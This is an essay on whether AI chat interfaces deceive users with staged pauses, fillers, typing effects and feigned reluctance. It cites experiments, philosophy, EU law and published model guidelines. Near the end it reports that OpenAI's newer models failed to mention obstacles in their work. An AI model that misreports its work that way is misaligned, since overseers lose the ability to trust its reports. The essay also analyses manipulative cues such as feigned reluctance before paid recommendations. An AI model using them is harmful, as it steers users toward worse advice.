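Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, built mock travel sites and asked 266 people to search for a flight. Some got their results at once. Others waited between 10 and 60 seconds, watching either a plain progress bar or a changing list of the airline sites the service was supposedly searching. Everyone saw the same flights, but people who had watched the list rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7, compared with 4.96 for those who had watched only the bar.

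Another 118 people tried two sites, one instant and one slow, and said which they would choose:

| What the slow site showed | Chose the slow site (30-second wait) | Chose the slow site (60-second wait) |
|---|---|---|
| The work it was doing | 62% | 63% |
| A progress bar only | 42% | 23% |

Gratitude seems to explain much of this. People who watched the list thought the site had worked harder for them, felt more grateful and valued it more. How much work they thought it had done mattered less. In a third experiment, some people read a list of about 100 sites and then saw only a progress bar while they waited. They thought the service had searched 53 sites, compared with 28 among people who watched the search, but they valued it less.

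Buell and Norton also varied the stated amount of work, with 3 sites for some people and 36 for others, and found no significant difference, but with 116 participants the experiment could easily have missed a real one. Showing the work raised ratings from 4.47 to 5.16 when there were 36 sites, but only from 4.43 to 4.65 when there were 3, and the smaller rise could be due to chance.

A show of effort can also backfire. On a mock dating site, a 15-second display of searching raised the average rating from 3.34 to 4.06 when the "perfect match" had an attractive photo, but lowered it from 3.24 to 2.47 when the photo was unattractive. Participants could see at a glance whether they liked the result. The nurse can't judge an answer about two drugs that way, so a show of effort by her assistant is less likely to backfire.

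Companies can show real work too. *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* reports food-service experiments in which customers and the staff preparing their food could see each other. Customers' ratings of quality rose by 22.2%, and service became 19.2% faster. The staff felt more appreciated, so the view into the kitchen, unlike a staged animation, may have improved the work as well as its image.

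### Deception that is supposed to help

In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (2013), Adar, Desney Tan and Teevan argue that designers should study helpful deception instead of treating all deception as taboo. They call a deception benevolent if it aims to benefit the user as well as the developer.

Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes some of Adar's examples of deception. In the 1960s, telephone engineers let misrouted calls go through to a wrong number instead of playing an error message. Most callers thought they had misdialled, hung up and tried again. Researchers have also experimented with rehabilitation robots that understate how hard a patient is pushing, so that she pushes past what she believes is her limit.

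Adar distinguishes these from malevolent deceptions, which benefit a system's owner at the user's expense. The phone calls are hard to classify. Callers avoided an annoying message, but the phone company also kept a reputation it hadn't earned, and its customers blamed themselves. A company that deceives its users for their own good usually gains something too, and the company decides what counts as their good. The robot's deception is easier to defend, since a patient who wants to recover would probably approve once she found out.

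### The argument over slow chatbots

Participants in a study by Tan and colleagues found GPT-4o more thoughtful when it was slow. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately slow replies and adjust the pace to the kind of task. Elgan (2026), in *AI researchers want AI to fake “thinking”*, describes this as making people wait longer for more serious requests, such as a moral dilemma, than for simple questions. He calls the practice unethical because it encourages people to believe that software deliberates as a person does, and he wants answers to arrive as fast as possible.

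Elgan has a good point about the delays but is unfair to the researchers. He writes that they want slow replies so that people will trust the answers more. Tan and colleagues found no reliable effect on trust in their experiment, and they warn against what he objects to. They worry that novices will trust slow answers too much and note that even a small artificial wait could be risky in healthcare. They want companies that shape the timing to tell users or give them control over it. Tan also told the student newspaper Washington Square News that a designer could make a model appear more powerful than it is just by slowing it down.

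The two sides disagree mainly about whether an artificial pause can ever be acceptable. Luria argues in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* that designers should resist even a well-timed "hmm", because a chatbot should be a tool that is clear about its limits.

### What makes an influence deceptive or manipulative?

Philosophers usually define deception as deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. That clearly covers a company that delays a reply to make users think the assistant is deliberating. But a company could also choose a delay without intending to deceive, by testing several on different groups of users and keeping the one with the highest ratings, without anybody asking why it did well. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) would still call some designs of this kind deceptive, because they hold that humanlike design deceives, intentionally or not, when it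 extends to claims of humanlikeness, agency and selfhood.

Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit may describe this company better. Frankfurt's bullshitter speaks for effect and doesn't care whether the words are true. A post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute applies the idea to chatbots' expressions of empathy, and it also fits a delay chosen because it gets good ratings. Some of the delayed questions may really be hard, but the company wouldn't know or care.

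Manipulation doesn't require a falsehood. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. The philosopher Robert Noggle argues instead that a manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator considers unwarranted. By Noggle's standard, the nurse's colleague manipulates her if he puts on a grave voice to make her more worried than he thinks she should be, but not if he sounds grave because he is worried.

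Another approach is to ask whether people would accept the influence if they understood it. The blog Practical Ethics gives the hypothetical example of someone who confides in a chatbot and then realises it has no more empathy than a bacterium. Some users would feel cheated and others wouldn't mind, so the answer can depend on the person.

Users may also play some part in their own deception. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026) argues that cues such as typing dots keep people responding by reflex, and that people could stop taking part once they recognise that they are doing so. That might help with typing dots, which everyone can see, but it wouldn't help the nurse, because she doesn't know about the delay.

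### A test for six designs

These accounts disagree about intention, which outsiders can rarely establish anyway. Three questions about the cue itself are easier to answer:

- Does it vary with the state it suggests?
- Does it help the user tell good answers from bad ones?
- Would it still work if the designer disclosed it?

A cue can reflect a model's real state without helping people judge its answers, as when a model works longer on some questions but is no less accurate on them. Asking whether a design would still work if people knew about it can help identify hidden influence, but failing this test doesn't always make a design harmful, even though it is grounds for suspicion. Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots* reports a trade-off between transparency and cooperation in a game that people played with bots, which suggests that disclosure can also undermine something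 useful.

| Design | Varies with the state it suggests? | Helps tell good answers from bad? | Works if disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 9-second delay | No | No | Not as a sign of thought |
| Wait caused by real computation | Partly | Depends on the model | Yes |
| Random "um" | No | No | Not as a sign of doubt |
| Hedge tied to measured uncertainty | Yes | Only if the measure tracks errors | Yes |
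| Feigned reluctance before a recommendation | No | No, and it can mislead | No |
| Confirmation before a risky action | Yes, if it appears only when there is a risk | Indirectly, by prompting a check | Yes |

A fixed delay is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. The same nine-second delay could be honest if the company gave it another purpose. Tan and colleagues suggest using a pause to ask learners what they expect the answer to include, which works even when learners know the pause is deliberate.

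A delay that varies with the seriousness of the question would probably mislead people more than a fixed one. Regular users get used to a constant wait. But if the assistant pauses longer before answering questions about drugs than questions about films, they will reasonably conclude that it is thinking harder, when the software has only sorted the questions by topic.

A wait can reflect real computation and still have a cause the user would never guess. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) describes research in which reasoning models took more steps to process information that defied common stereotypes than information that confirmed them. A user who took the extra time as a sign of a difficult question would be partly right, but the difficulty came from the stereotype.

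An "um" inserted at random makes an assistant sound as if it is searching its memory when it isn't. This is worse than a silence of the same length, because a silence could have many causes.

A hedge can be no more reliable than the measurement behind it. Ilyankou, Cavazzi and Haworth (2026), in *The Scenic Route to Deception*, propose one for walking directions. An ordinary routing program would calculate the route and pass on an uncertainty score, which would trigger a warning that the language model couldn't leave out. The assistant might say that its GPS signal is weak and suggest checking the street sign. This hedge gives a reason for the doubt and a way to check, and an outsider could audit it. Ilyankou and colleagues haven't yet tested the proposal on users, and they expect too many warnings to tire people or make them doubt reliable directions.

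**Feigned reluctance** is the clearest case of manipulation in the table. Suppose half of an assistant's recommendations earn its maker a commission. The paid recommendations suit the user 50% of the time, and the others 80%. The assistant says "I hesitate to suggest this" before 80% of the paid recommendations and 10% of the others. Recommendations with that preface then suit her 53% of the time, and those without it 75%. A user who takes reluctance as a sign of sincerity will favour the worse advice.

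*The Siren Song of LLMs*, a 2025 catalogue of manipulative designs, includes padded replies that keep people talking and simulated authority, in which a model takes on the tone of a doctor or lawyer without the expertise or accountability. A grave pause before medical advice could be part of simulating that authority.

It can be hard to tell manipulation from an honest mistake, but checking who profits helps. Ilyankou and colleagues describe an app that sends a walker on a detour past shops that have paid for the foot traffic, and calls the route "lively". They propose comparing each suggested route with the fastest one. If the detour takes longer and a business gains from it, the app would have to disclose the payment. If nobody gains, the detour is more likely to be an error. This test suits maps, but most advice has no such baseline for comparison.

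A confirmation step tells the user that an action is risky and gives them a chance to stop it, without making any claim about the assistant's thoughts. For example, a coding assistant might ask before it deletes a folder. If it asked before every action, people would click through without reading.

### When an honest cue misleads

Some cues mislead people even though nobody faked them. *Honest Non-Signals* (2026) discusses Andrew Maynard's argument that an assistant's fluency, helpfulness and lack of any stake in being believed are genuine. Maynard thinks the main risk may come from these traits rather than from deception or inaccuracy. A person who speaks fluently about drug interactions has usually studied them, but a listener who applies that rule to a language model makes a mistake.

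Text that appears gradually is a similar case. *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability* (2025) describes the typing effect in early chat interfaces as an animation unrelated to the computation, which had already finished. If so, the effect was purely for show. But this description can't fit every interface, because software can display each token as the model produces it. The text then appears gradually because the model is still generating it, and a user who takes this for careful composition is misreading a cue that wasn't faked.

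A company can't be responsible for every mistaken inference its users make, but it becomes more responsible once it knows about the mistake. DeepSeek-R1's longest answers to mathematics problems were its least accurate. If a company learned that users took the long waits for such answers as a sign of extra care, and didn't correct them because satisfaction was high, it would be profiting from a belief it knew to be false. Shortening the wait wouldn't make the answers more accurate. When an answer takes unusually long, the company could instead add a note to tell users that such answers are more often wrong and show them how to check the answer.

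### Is some theatre harmless?

The best defence of these designs is that they make conversation easier and deceive nobody about anything important. People don't resent a computer for showing them folders that aren't really there. If a voice assistant goes silent for six seconds, a caller may think the line has dropped, and a "hmm" prevents that.

Users also seem to like displays that imitate typing. A Taiwanese news report, *AI 聊天不只拚算力 模擬人類「打字停頓」滿意度翻倍* (林, 2026), describes an analysis of a French government platform where people compare chatbots. Users favoured answers that appeared gradually in 57% of comparisons and those that appeared all at once in 29%. Another study in the report found that a "typing" icon gave people a stronger sense of company and made them less impatient. Neither result shows that the display led anyone to believe a wrong answer.

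An icon can show that the assistant has heard the question without implying that it is pondering, but it only partly replaces a filler like "hmm". In virtual reality, human-like fillers made waits feel shorter and a loading icon did not. Giving up the "hmm" would make some conversations less pleasant.

A stronger reply is that human touches can affect people's judgment as well as their comfort. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". The study was about conversational style in general, so it doesn't show that a single "hmm" has this effect, but it does make it risky to assume that friendliness has no effect on judgment.

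A fake pause may be comforting, but adding fake pauses also makes real ones less useful as a sign of doubt. Suppose an assistant's pauses were as informative as those of the hesitant advisor in the earlier example, whose answers were right 57% of the time after a hesitation and 80% overall. If the designer adds fake pauses to half of the remaining answers, the share of answers that are right after a pause rises from 57% to 75%. Per 100 answers, a user who checks after every pause now needs 64 checks to catch 16 errors, instead of 28 checks to catch 12.

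Letting users choose would meet some of these objections. *AI chatbots need ‘deception mode’* (2026) builds on a proposal by Jesse Gray, a bioethicist at Ghent University, for therapy chatbots whose humanlike qualities stay off until the user turns them on. The column proposes extending this to all chatbots and having users turn the mode on each time. Few people would like doing that before every chat, but developers could easily offer a permanent setting for pauses and fillers.

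### What European law covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2, 2025. The ban applies only if a system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

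A nine-second delay before an advertising slogan falls far below this threshold. Feigned reluctance might reach it if it led someone to make a ruinous investment. The nurse's case falls in between. If a fake pause persuaded her to run two incompatible drugs together, the harm could be serious, and the company need not have intended it. But a regulator would have to show that the pause had impaired her judgment, which would be difficult on the present evidence.

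Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. It doesn't require them to explain a delay, so an assistant can announce that it is an AI and then pretend to think.

An older law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, may be more useful against small tricks because it does not require significant harm. It forbids businesses to mislead consumers into a purchase they would not otherwise have made. It would be the obvious law to use against a company that charged extra for a "deep thinking" mode that only waited longer.

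### What AI companies ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should behave, and these go further on honesty than the AI Act. Feigned reluctance would break three rules in the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. Claude should never try to create a false impression of itself or the world, whether through false statements, misleading implications or selective emphasis. It should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

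OpenAI's Model Spec says that, by default, its models should not mislead users, either by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. It also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking discourages hedging everything, because a needless hedge turns the best result into the second best. The model should express doubt when the doubt would or should change what the user does.

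Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but models don't always comply, as OpenAI found when its newer models failed to mention obstacles in their work. The documents also deal mainly with what the model writes, while a delay can come from the software around the model, as in the experiment with GPT-4o. If the nurse asked her assistant why it had taken nine seconds, even an honest model might have no way of knowing.
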